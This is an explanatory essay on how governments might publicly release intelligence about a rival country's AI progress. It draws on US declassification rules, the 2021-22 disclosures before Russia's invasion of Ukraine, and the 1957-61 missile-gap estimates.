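# Strategic declassification of intelligence on rival AI progress

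## How does a secret assessment become public?

Strategic declassification is the deliberate public release of secret intelligence to change what an audience believes or does. Governments seldom did it during the Cold War. The best-known modern case is the series of American and British releases about Russia's plans before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Governments now face the same choice about artificial intelligence. A government may believe that a rival country's laboratories will soon have a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time, or that the rival has fallen further behind than newspapers report. Much of the evidence is secret, so the government must decide whether to make its assessment public.

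How a secret assessment becomes public depends partly on what there is to publish. Usually that is a judgment analysts have pieced together from fragments of evidence, and rarely a stolen document that states the facts.

### From raw reports to an estimate

Intelligence agencies start with raw reports, such as an intercepted message, a satellite image of a building site or an informant's account of a meeting. They call the people, intercepts, satellites and techniques behind these reports "sources and methods". Agencies also use open-source intelligence, which comes from public or commercial material such as scientific papers, company filings and satellite images that anyone can buy. Analysts compare all this material, discount what they distrust and write down their conclusions. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) for all US intelligence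 agencies, requires them to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. This makes publication easier because officials can release a judgment while withholding the information behind it.

The most formal product of this work in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint written judgment by all the intelligence agencies on one question. Its summary conclusions, the key judgments, come first and are the part that governments most often publish. *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 memo for members of Congress from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes how an NIE is produced. A senior policymaker or congressional leader requests it, and a national intelligence officer circulates terms of reference that set the questions, the division of the drafting and the schedule. Analysts from several agencies write a draft. Agency representatives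 then review it line by line, give each key judgment a confidence level and check the quality of the sources with the people who collected the reports. Finally, the agency heads approve the result. The process normally takes several months and sometimes more than a year, though the agencies finished their 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons in under a month.

Policymakers may ask the question an estimate addresses, but the safeguards listed in the CIA's public reading room exclude them from analysis and coordination. The safeguards also allow any agency to dissent from any part of an estimate, with its disagreement with the joint judgment recorded in the text or in a footnote.

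The NIE format would suit an estimate about AI badly in one respect. NIEs deal with foreign developments and do not directly compare American capabilities with foreign ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) explains. Yet the number people most want to know about a rival's AI is its lag, the time by which one country's best models trail another's on a stated measure. Calculating a lag requires knowing how capable both countries' best models are, and the American ones include models that private companies have not released. Analysts could get around this by using a public American model for the comparison.

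### Likelihood and confidence

Here is what such a judgment might look like. The laboratory and the facts are invented.

> By next June, Laboratory X will very likely finish a model that performs as well on a fixed set of programming tasks as the best American model now on sale. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because two independent sources describe the training run, but neither has seen test results.

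"Very likely" has a numerical meaning here. ODNI's rules give analysts two sets of words for probability and attach a range to each step:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
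| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts use terms like "likely" to cover wide ranges of probability. A newspaper reader told that Laboratory X will "likely" catch up may think this is almost certain, when the analysts could mean a chance only slightly above 50 percent.

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the grounds for a judgment are, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Suppose two analysts both see a roughly even chance that Laboratory X will make its new system an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and so test. The first has read the minutes of a board meeting and knows that the directors are split, while the second knows nothing about the company's plans. The next good report could change the second analyst's estimate a lot but would barely change the first's. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put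 a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, which is why the invented judgment takes two sentences.

The rule has not ended the confusion. In a 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University, the agencies' own college, argued that probability and confidence are distinct but inseparable because they rest on much of the same evidence. As an example of a nonsensical judgment, they gave a low-confidence forecast that one country "almost certainly" will invade another. They also found that most agencies used the same three confidence levels, low, moderate and high, but disagreed on the criteria. All of them put the quality of the sources first, while some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that the adversary was deceiving them. "Moderate" seemed to be the default for most products.

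So the label in the invented judgment is less useful to a reader than the words after "because", which show what the analysts have and what they lack. Unfortunately, a security reviewer would most want to cut those same words.

### The steps of a release

A release normally starts with a policymaker who wants to use intelligence in public. In *Out of the Shadows* (2026), Frank Leith Jones, a fellow of the US Army War College, describes a simple process behind the Ukraine releases. A team from several agencies, working under the White House's National Security Council staff, chose classified material it wanted to share with other countries or publish, and sent it to the intelligence agencies. Their experts replied with what could be released and made clear that they would not reveal the sources or methods behind it. The agencies remained hesitant about publishing some of their most sensitive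 information.

Between review and publication, officials downgrade the information, which means they lower its secrecy level, often after removing details that show how an agency obtained it. In the Laboratory X example, the secret report might read, "A manager at a cloud company told us on 3 March that Laboratory X has rented 60,000 chips at a site near the capital, for a training run that starts on 4 April." After downgrading, the public version might read, "Laboratory X has probably begun a large training run." All the removed details would have helped the laboratory's security staff find the manager. But downgrading tends to remove the checkable details first. Here, an outside expert would need the number of chips to check the claim, because compute, the computing power used to train and run a model, is one of the few rough guides to how capable the model could be.

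If the report came from an ally, reviewers would in practice also want to ask that ally before using it, because American rules presume that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information harms national security.

Approval can come before the agencies vet individual items. Before the Ukraine releases, according to Jones, President Joe Biden told the intelligence chiefs to start downgrading intelligence after his national security adviser had discussed with them how to do it. The agencies then vetted individual items. Most of what was released was finished analysis. Seto (2022), in *Weaponized Disclosure of Intelligence in the Russia-Ukraine War*, a commentary from Japan's defence research institute, calls the published material the tip of the iceberg compared with what the two governments had collected.

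### Who may approve it

*Executive Order 13526* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), signed by President Barack Obama, sets the American rules for classifying and declassifying information. It defines three levels of secrecy by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Ordinarily, the official who classified a piece of information, or that official's successor or supervisor, may declassify it, and must do so once it no longer meets the standard for classification.

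Two provisions matter more for strategic releases because they apply to information that agencies would still prefer to protect. Section 3.1(c) allows the Director of National Intelligence to declassify or downgrade intelligence relating to sources, methods or activities, or to direct an agency to do so. The director must first consult the head of the agency that originated the intelligence, but the text does not require the agency head to agree.

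Section 3.1(d) of the order presumes that information which still qualifies for secrecy still needs protection. In "some exceptional cases", however, the public interest in disclosure may outweigh that need, and then officials should declassify the information. The agency head or a senior agency official weighs the public interest against the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The decision is discretionary, and the provision gives nobody a right to contest it in court. *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) points out that the order does not define the public interest. Two honest officials could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same estimate of a rival's AI, and nothing in the text would settle the disagreement. But officials may not keep information classified to hide an administrative error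 or to spare an agency embarrassment, so they could not keep an old estimate secret merely because it was badly wrong about a rival's lag.

The president has the constitutional power to declassify documents from any part of the executive branch. The Senate's intelligence committee can also vote to disclose information in the public interest. The president then has five days to object in writing, and if he does, the full Senate considers the question in closed session. The House has a similar procedure. Executive Order 13526 was still the reference point in August 2026, when the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) included a proposed duty to notify Congress of releases under sections 3.1(c) and 3.1(d) of the order.

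The standard procedures for releasing secrets are of little help with AI. Unless officials set an earlier date, they mark information for declassification after ten years, which they can extend to twenty-five. By then, an estimate of next year's models would be of only historical interest. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a document, but the agency decides whether to release it, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified information.

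Releasing information is easier than taking it back. The order allows an agency to reclassify published information only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the material without drawing undue attention to it. This is close to impossible once the material has appeared on a website.

### Five ways for intelligence to reach the public

Formal declassification is the most straightforward way to make a secret assessment public. Officials remove the secrecy marking from all or part of an existing document and publish it with a note of the change. The key judgments of a National Intelligence Estimate are well suited to this. In December 2007, for example, the Director of National Intelligence released an unclassified version of the key judgments on Iran's nuclear programme.

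Alternatively, analysts can write a report to be unclassified from the start. Under the order, they should, whenever practicable, put secret material in a separate addendum or prepare a version for the lowest possible level of secrecy. The unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons that followed the 2002 estimate is an example of a report written for release. Because such a report has no black bars, readers can't tell how much the writers left out. This is a case of selective release, in which a government publishes some of what it knows and withholds the rest. The choice of what to publish shapes the reader's conclusion, a risk that the other forms of release share.

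When an official testifies to Congress in an open hearing, the prepared statement will have been reviewed beforehand. Answers to lawmakers' questions are harder to control, and a careful witness will offer to continue in closed session.

An authorised briefing to reporters gives a government more freedom. On 3 December 2021 American officials spoke off the record to *The Washington Post* and handed over a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs of Russian forces. The White House had planned the story, but no official had to put their name to it. Jones and Seto both call this a leak, as journalists would, but it differs in law from an unauthorised leak because someone with the authority to release the material had decided to do so.

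An unauthorised leak falls outside strategic declassification because the government did not choose it. Under the order, leaked information stays classified. If a newspaper prints a stolen estimate of Laboratory X, officials who hold a copy of the estimate still may not discuss it.

### Who the audiences are

Seto argues that a release can aim at several audiences and affects each through a different mechanism, so catch-all terms such as "information warfare" explain little. A release about a rival's AI progress has at least five audiences. The rival government and its laboratories learn how much others can see, and may change their plans or their security. Allies may join restrictions on chip exports, or refuse to. The home public judges how urgent the matter is. Legislators write the budgets and the laws. Industry includes the companies that build AI models, make chips and rent out computing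 power, and most of their staff cannot read classified documents.

A published assessment reaches every audience at once. A sentence meant to persuade an ally that Laboratory X is close behind will also reveal to Laboratory X that somebody is watching it, and may prompt American companies to hurry.

Governments can talk to most of these audiences in private. They brief allies behind closed doors, and the congressional intelligence committees receive NIEs in classified form. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2026 bill would add a three-year pilot scheme for sharing intelligence with frontier AI developers. Governments can also message a rival privately, as Biden did in November 2021 when he sent the CIA director to Moscow to tell the Russian leadership that the United States had noticed its troops. Only the home public has no private channel. A government that publishes an assessment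 to influence any other audience therefore needs a reason why a private conversation would not have been enough.

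## What did the releases before Russia's invasion of Ukraine achieve?

The Biden administration tried private conversations first. In mid-October 2021, advisers showed President Biden intercepts, informants' reports and satellite images that appeared to show a Russian plan to attack Ukraine on several fronts that winter. Two weeks later, at the G20 summit in Rome, he described some of this to the leaders of France, Germany, Italy and Britain. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible, according to Jones. In early November William Burns, the CIA director, flew to Moscow. Vladimir Putin was isolating in Sochi because of Covid, so Burns warned him over a Kremlin phone line of the consequences Russia would face if it invaded. Burns flew home believing that Putin had already decided to attack.

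Later that month Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of NATO's 30 members in Brussels, and several of them did not believe her. Their scepticism and the failure of Burns's trip reportedly pushed the administration towards publishing the intelligence.

### From December to the invasion

The administration tested the idea on 3 December with its planned leak to *The Washington Post*. The officials said Russia was preparing an offensive for early 2022 with as many as 100 battalion tactical groups (self-contained combat units) and about 175,000 troops. Fifty of the groups were already in place. Four days later, Biden warned Putin in a two-hour video call that an invasion would bring severe economic penalties and more weapons for Ukraine.

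In January the releases shifted from the size of the Russian force to how the war would start. On 14 January the Pentagon said Russia had already positioned operatives for a "false flag" operation in eastern Ukraine, an attack on Russia's own side that Moscow would blame on Ukraine. On 20 January the United States accused Russian intelligence of recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to take over the government, and named four people, two of them sitting members of parliament. Two days later the British Foreign Office named Yevhen Murayev, a former member of parliament, as Moscow's possible choice to lead the country. Prime Minister Boris Johnson told the House of Commons on 25 January that Britain had declassified "compelling intelligence" about a planned puppet regime to help deter Russia. By the end of the month American officials had also described Russian field hospitals and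 stocks of blood near the border.

The most detailed claim came on 3 February, when a State Department spokesman said Russia planned to make a fake video of a Ukrainian massacre of Russian speakers, using corpses, actors playing mourners, and Ukrainian equipment and Turkish-made drones as props. British analysts examined the intelligence themselves and publicly agreed with the claim. The timing mattered because the lower house of Russia's parliament was about to consider recognising the separatist regions of eastern Ukraine as independent.

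On 10 February the intelligence agencies told the White House to expect an attack on about the 16th or 17th. The next day Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, told Americans to leave Ukraine because an invasion could come "any day now". After Russia announced that it was pulling troops back, American officials said on 16 February that it had instead added perhaps 7,000. On 17 February Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council what steps he expected Russia to take, starting with a manufactured pretext. He said he would gladly accept criticism if Russia changed course and proved him wrong. Putin recognised the separatist regions on 21 February, and his forces invaded at four in the morning on 24 February.

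Dylan and Maguire, who study intelligence at King's College London and Leiden University, note in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (2022) that the kind of evidence the two governments released changed. Until January, the governments relied mainly on public material and less sensitive satellite images. After that, they described Russian schemes that they had probably learned about from more sensitive sources. Dylan and Maguire suggest that Russia's plans may have become more concrete, or that the two governments may have stopped hoping to deter Putin and started trying to control how the world would understand the war.

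### Why name a pretext in advance?

A staged atrocity works only if people hear about it before they hear any other explanation. By the time investigators have shown who did it, the army has moved. In 2014, when Russian soldiers without insignia took over Crimea, American intelligence officials stopped the White House from telling even NATO what they knew, and the confusion helped Russia. If officials publish Russia's plan to film a fake massacre, people will already have an explanation when the film appears.

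An invented example shows why detail matters. Suppose a viewer thinks a video of a massacre is equally likely to be real or staged, then remembers that the United States described a video just like it three weeks earlier. If Russia was planning a fake, American agencies had perhaps a 30 percent chance of finding out and describing it. If the massacre was real and nobody planned a fake, they had perhaps a 3 percent chance of describing the video by a lucky guess. The warning is ten times more likely in the first case, so the viewer should now think there is about a 91 percent chance that the video is staged.

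Now suppose the Americans had said only that Russia might do something provocative. A government could easily say that whether or not a plot existed. The chance of its saying so might be 30 percent if there was a plot and 20 percent if there was not, so a viewer who thought a plot 50 percent likely should move only to 60 percent. A viewer who thinks Washington accuses Russia of plots whatever the facts should not move at all. The corpses, mourners and drones in the February claim therefore made it more convincing, but only to people who thought the Americans would not have made them up.

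Dates help in a different way, because anyone can check whether an invasion predicted for mid-February has happened. But people will stop listening to a government that keeps missing its dates, and the administration came close to that point. According to Jones, officials publicly gave a date, saw it pass, gave a vaguer range and then stopped giving dates. Some people accused them of crying wolf. The agencies had a good excuse, since Putin and his small circle were still deciding when their forces would be ready and had not told their field commanders about the war plan. Even so, the releases would have looked much worse if the invasion had come a week or two later.

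Exposing a planned pretext can prevent the event that would have confirmed the intelligence. Jake Harrington, an intelligence fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, raised this problem a few days after the invasion in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* (2022). If the fake video never appears, the intelligence may have been wrong, or the Russians may have dropped the plan because the Americans had exposed it. Blinken's offer to accept criticism has the same problem, because if Russia had not invaded, he could have said that his warnings had worked.

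The public could check some claims much better than others. Commercial satellite companies photographed the tanks and field camps, and amateur investigators followed troop movements through social media videos and soldiers' dating apps. Nobody outside government could check the names of officials Russia had allegedly recruited or the script of its alleged fake video. The invasion confirmed the main claim, that Russia planned to attack, and most people then gave the smaller, unproven claims the benefit of the doubt.

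### Did the releases deter Russia?

The releases did not prevent the invasion. Putin invaded on roughly the scale and along roughly the lines that the Americans had described. People disagree about whether anyone should have expected the releases to stop him, and about whether they at least slowed him down.

Joshua Huminski, who directs a centre on intelligence at a Washington research institute, argues in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* (2023) that it would have been naive to expect disclosure to stop the war, and that little short of Ukraine's surrender could have. He thinks the main aim from the start was to persuade allies, and that deterrence was secondary. Officials often said otherwise. Johnson spoke of deterrence, and Blinken told the Security Council that he had come to prevent a war. It is hard to know how far they believed this, given that Burns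 had come back from Moscow in November with the impression that Putin had made up his mind.

Jones explains the failure by drawing on the Israeli scholar Ofek Riemer, who has written with Daniel Sobelman about "coercive disclosure", the publication of intelligence to put pressure on an opponent. Exposure can coerce an opponent only if it harms something he cares about, such as his reputation or the legitimacy of his actions. Putin thought he could bear the harm. Russia had built up financial reserves, Europe depended on its oil and gas, Germany was changing chancellors, and France was heading into an election. Putin also expected to win quickly. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight, so Putin could learn from a release that the West knew his plans, but not that it would stop him.

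A government can deter an attack by threatening punishment or by convincing the attacker that he will fail. American officials could truthfully threaten sanctions, but their deterrent message was weaker because they could not easily use their intelligence to show Putin that he would fail, since they thought he would take Kyiv within days.

Jones credits the releases with disrupting and delaying the invasion. Some evidence supports this. According to officials who spoke to the press before the war, intercepts showed Russian intelligence and military officers worrying about how much the Americans knew, and a hunt for moles takes time and damages trust. The expected date of the attack also slipped from about 16 February to about 22 February, and the attack came on the 24th. But the first two dates were American estimates and may have been wrong. Officials also said at the time that Putin would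 not want to spoil the Beijing Winter Olympics, which ended on 20 February, and that explains the timing at least as well. Dylan and Maguire leave the question to future historians with access to Russian archives, which seems right.

### Did they unite the allies?

American allies doubted the intelligence for several reasons. Huminski traces much of the French and German suspicion to the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, when Washington published intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist. Blinken acknowledged in his Security Council speech that some people remembered earlier intelligence that had not been borne out. The agencies then added to the doubt by withholding their raw reports, though they had good reasons to do so. Officials in Paris and Berlin could not see the sources, so the releases looked to them rather like those before the Iraq war.

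Iraq was not the only reason. Dylan and Maguire point out that French and German agencies had less access to Russia than the American and British agencies did. The leaders of France and Germany also wanted freedom to negotiate with Putin, which a public campaign against him would have restricted. French intelligence officers had concluded on their own that Russia was bluffing, and they knew that the Anglo-American material was meant to influence them. France was still saying publicly that no invasion was coming almost until the day before it came. General Eric Vidaud, the head of French military intelligence, later lost his job over the mistake.

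A month of private meetings and phone calls in late 2021 persuaded the sceptical governments to start planning in case the intelligence was right, though they still disagreed about it. Most of this happened before the public campaign had properly begun.

The public releases added to the pressure on the French and German governments, because legislators, journalists and campaigners could read the claims in newspapers and ask why their governments were doing so little. Dylan and Maguire trace the effect in the statements of Olaf Scholz, the new German chancellor. In December and early January his government seemed to want a fresh start with Moscow and described the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia as a private business project. By mid-February he was warning of serious consequences and calling Russia's claims of genocide ridiculous. Yet he would not publicly threaten to cancel the pipeline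 or end Germany's policy against sending lethal weapons until Putin recognised the separatist regions and then invaded. The releases deserve some credit for Scholz's tougher statements, but his policies changed only in response to Putin's actions.

Huminski nevertheless calls the effort to persuade allies "decidedly successful", mainly because they responded quickly after the invasion. Several governments had agreed on sanctions in the days before the attack, and allies increased their weapons deliveries two days after it began. The comparison with 2014, when NATO was divided and slow, seems to support him. But 2014 differed in other ways too. Allies could argue more easily about a few thousand soldiers without insignia than about an army marching on a European capital, and they might have responded quickly to the army even without a warning.

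The timing of the shift doesn't settle the matter either, because the Russian force kept growing while the releases continued. To separate the effect of the releases from that of the buildup, researchers would want opinion surveys from just before and just after a release, or an experiment in which only some participants read an official claim. In March 2022, Harrington thought it was impossible to know whether the disclosures had rallied the allies. Most of the later testimony comes from the officials who ran the campaign. Burns has said that the credibility of American intelligence helped cement the alliance, which may well be true, but he is not a neutral judge.

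My reading of the evidence in plain terms is that preparation time is the best-supported gain.

 

Governments that doubted the warnings had still worked out by February what they would do if the warnings proved correct.

### Did they blunt Russian disinformation?

The exposures seem to have made Russia's staged incidents less useful, though they did not stop Russia from staging them. In the last week before the invasion, Moscow blamed Ukraine for a car bombing in the Donbas, the eastern region that the separatists partly held, and claimed that Ukrainians were preparing some kind of radioactive event. American officials publicly called the second claim false. As the invasion began, Richard Moore, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, said that no amount of Russian disinformation could now disguise an unprovoked attack.

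Huminski goes a little further and suggests that the warnings may have led Russia to drop some planned provocations. He notes that this assumes Russia needed a pretext and meant it for a Western audience. If the staged videos were meant for Russian viewers, who heard little of what a Pentagon spokesman said, exposing them in Washington would have mattered much less.

Even Western reporters questioned the claims. At the State Department briefing on 3 February, Matt Lee of the Associated Press repeatedly asked for evidence for the fake video. The spokesman, Ned Price, replied that his statement was itself the declassified information. Lee was right that an assertion is not evidence, but Price was following the rules for protecting sources. Any release that describes a plot without showing how the government learned of it will produce the same argument.

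The campaign did much worse outside the West. Huminski judges that it largely failed to shape opinion in China, India and the poorer countries of the global South. Independent investigators had confirmed some of the claims, but this made little difference there because people already inclined to distrust Washington could dismiss groups such as Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, as fronts for the CIA. In the terms of the invented example, these viewers thought the warning about as likely whether or not a plot existed.

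### Did they prepare Ukraine?

Blinken privately gave President Volodymyr Zelensky the warning on 2 November 2021, at the climate conference in Glasgow, before it became public. Zelensky found it too vague and asked, in effect, why the United States had sent mostly defensive weapons if the danger was so urgent. When his foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, pressed American officials for details later that month, they offered none.

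The public releases then gave Zelensky a new problem, because he feared that talk of war would wreck the economy and that a full mobilisation would let Putin claim Ukraine was provoking a fight. His advisers also worried that the American predictions might help start the war. Ukraine's military intelligence service, however, needed little convincing. Its chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said publicly on 20 November that Russia was preparing to attack in January or February, and that his estimates of the timing almost matched the American ones.

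The most important help reached Ukraine through secret channels and was far more specific than anything the public heard. On 12 January Burns went to Kyiv and told Zelensky that Russian airborne troops planned to seize Hostomel, an airport northwest of the capital, to speed up the capture of the city. Jones credits American intelligence with helping the Ukrainians repel the assault there on the first day of the invasion. On the evening of 22 February, officials in Washington learned that the full invasion was about to start and that Kuleba was still in the State Department building after a meeting. They cleared a version of the intelligence for him in 15 minutes. He later said it described the Russian units, their targets and the order in which they would attack.

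Publishing the intelligence did little to prepare Ukraine's government directly and caused it some trouble. It may have helped indirectly by making it easier for Western politicians to justify sending weapons.

### Right about the invasion, wrong about the fighting

The agencies correctly predicted the invasion but misjudged how it would go. In the October briefing, Biden's advisers predicted that two Russian forces would come from the north and take Kyiv within a few days, that Russian agents would kill or remove Zelensky, and that Ukraine would survive only as a rump state in the west. They said Ukrainians would resist but did not expect the resistance to succeed. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his colleagues also had doubts about Zelensky as a leader. Kyiv held, and by June 2022 the agencies were reviewing why they had overestimated the Russian army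 and underestimated the Ukrainian one.

The same analysts, with the same sources, got some things very right and others very wrong. To judge whether Putin would attack, they had to find out about a decision that a small group of people were making. That group had to discuss it, write orders and move supplies, and each step left something to intercept or photograph. The analysts had penetrated the Russian leadership at several levels, and the preparations fitted what they heard. Dylan and Maguire argue that nobody ships blood and bridging equipment to a border on that scale as a bluff.

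Spying could not reveal how the fighting would go, because nobody knew. It depended on whether Russian supply columns would keep moving, whether Ukrainian units would hold when they lost contact with headquarters, whether Zelensky would stay in Kyiv, and how many foreign weapons would arrive. Analysts could count tanks on both sides, but many of the things that decided the battle could not be counted beforehand. Excellent sources in Moscow may even have made it easier to wrongly expect a quick Russian victory. The Russian plan assumed one, and the head of Britain's signals intelligence agency later said that Putin's own advisers had been afraid to tell him how hard Ukraine would fight. Analysts who saw the plan would learn what Putin intended, but they could also adopt his false assumptions.

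The French and Germans made something like the opposite mistake. In Brussels in November, their officials had objected that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had at the border. This was a good military judgment, in some ways better than the American one, but they wrongly concluded that Putin would see it too and would therefore not attack.

Readers of published assessments tend to trust or distrust an agency as a whole. Someone who saw the American warnings of an invasion come true on 24 February had good reason to believe the next American forecast, but would have been misled if that forecast was that Kyiv would fall by the weekend.

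## What happened when governments published estimates of a rival's weapons?

The American forecast that Kyiv would fall within days was an estimate of capability, meaning what a rival's forces could do, and an assessment of another country's AI would mostly be the same kind of estimate. The best-documented precedent is the "missile gap", the American belief between 1957 and 1961 that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads between the two countries.

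### Estimating missiles from factories

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful ICBM test, and within weeks Soviet rockets had launched the first two artificial satellites. That December the American intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. They had little evidence. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a secret CIA history released in 2011, describes analysts who could follow test flights but could not find any launch site outside the test range. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. When Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June.

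Because the agencies had no missiles to count, they estimated how many Soviet factories could make. In the joint estimate of February 1960, the low forecast matched the output of one missile plant and the high forecast the output of two. If a hypothetical plant could finish five missiles a month, one plant would make 180 in three years and two would make 360, so a forecast could reach the hundreds even if no one had seen a missile at a launch site.

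This arithmetic gives the largest force the Soviet Union could have had if it kept its factories busy, but there were already signs that it would not. A panel of engineers and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected the Soviets to reach 30 to 40 test flights by July 1959, but they had made only 25 by August. The panel concluded that the pace was "deliberate", and the agencies gave up the idea of a crash programme. Since tests of the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, were still going on, everyone assumed that Moscow meant to deploy it widely, but Soviet leaders had decided to build very few. The SS-6 was reliable but huge, it needed elaborate support facilities, and its super-cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long, so they preferred to wait for a smaller model.

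The CIA's missile analysts were uneasy about the lack of evidence of Soviet missile deployment. They asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States, and estimated that a Soviet force of 500 would need up to half a million construction workers, who should have left traces even in a closed country. Air Force intelligence replied that collectors were missing the evidence, and produced a long list of suspected launch sites. An interagency group checked about 95 locations in the spring of 1960. It confirmed one, the known test range, and called four others possible.

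The Army's intelligence chief correctly explained the error in a footnote to the next estimate, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. He argued that much of the direct evidence was negative and that his colleagues overestimated the Soviet force because they dismissed that evidence as insufficient.

### Leaks and an election

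In December 1957 *The Washington Post* obtained the Gaither report, a secret study by outside experts for President Dwight Eisenhower, and ran it under the headline "Secret Report Sees U.S. in Grave Peril". A commentary published with *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise*, a speech by the Harvard business professor Livingston, connects this leak to the missile-gap charges of the 1960 campaign. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, had already made the charge in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, where he predicted that the gap would be most dangerous from 1960 to 1964.

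By early 1960 the official figures were falling, which made people more suspicious. Eisenhower's defence secretary had told Congress in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Both were reasonable things to estimate, but a senator who had heard only the two numbers could easily conclude that the administration had changed the method to get a better answer. Lyndon Johnson called Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, before a closed Senate hearing on 29 January and said the senators wanted to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles said repeatedly that the change also reflected new evidence, but he did not convince them.

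Eisenhower could have answered his critics better by showing them the U-2's photographs, but the flights were secret until 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a plane on its way to photograph two suspected launch sites. He then stopped the flights over the Soviet Union.

Kennedy kept warning of a missile gap during his campaign for president, although, according to Military Wiki, Dulles had briefed him and Johnson in July. CHISE's *Missile gap*, a copy of an old encyclopedia article, mentions a debate among historians over whether he ignored the truth because the claim was useful. The secret record makes this accusation look too harsh. In the estimate of 1 August 1960, a few days after the briefing, Dulles chose a forecast of 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memo to the CIA's head of analysis, shows that the agency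 had expected 150 by mid-1961, the Army and Navy 50, and the Air Force 200. Kennedy could have read the whole record and still concluded that there was a gap, but he would also have seen that the agencies' forecasts for mid-1961 differed by a factor of four, which his speeches hardly reflected.

### What the satellites found

The August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, and its drafters conceded that they had no direct evidence of the production rate. Later that month the American satellite programme Corona returned its first usable film. The pictures were blurrier than the U-2's but covered far more ground, and by the summer of 1961 they had revealed launch sites under construction. Around the same time analysts worked out that a new missile had exploded on its pad in October 1960, which meant the Soviets were already moving on from the SS-6. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel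 spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed.

In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The table compares the forecasts with the real numbers, which come from American analysis of the whole Soviet programme later in the 1960s.

| Date | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force dissent, February 1960 | Joint estimate, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
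|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (as of September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

All the agencies made the same mistake about the SS-6, and even the low end of their joint range for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. People often blame the missile gap on the Air Force, which wanted Congress to fund its bombers and missiles. Its long-range forecasts were the worst, but its mid-1961 figure was within the joint range.

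Analysts could forecast much better once they had pictures of actual building sites. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the September 1961 estimate published by the Office of the Historian, counted the known launch complexes, added some for those analysts had probably missed, and allowed for construction time. Its range for mid-1963 contained the true figure. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250.

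### Gilpatric's speech

The new estimate leaked within four days of its date. On 25 September 1961, Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had loudly promoted the missile gap, told his readers that the estimated maximum Soviet force had dropped from about 200 missiles to well under 50. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had let the same news slip to reporters early in the year, before the administration was ready. In an interview that the Boston broadcaster WGBH has put online, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, called the slip a "3-day wonder" and recalled that it embarrassed the White House.

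Gilpatric gave the planned version on 21 October, to a meeting of business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. *Time* printed extracts as *Our Real Strength* and reported that the State Department and Kennedy had both approved the text. Gilpatric described American bombers, submarines and missiles in some detail, and said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. A news story from the time, reposted on Realtime1960s as *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*, quotes him as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take Kremlin boasts at face value.

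Gilpatric's speech was an unusual case of strategic declassification because nearly all the numbers in it described American forces. He did not say how many missiles the Soviets had or how he knew. He left listeners to work out the Soviet position from the American figures, so the release did little harm to the intelligence agencies. Khrushchev could guess that the Americans had found some way of seeing inside his country, but he already knew about the U-2.

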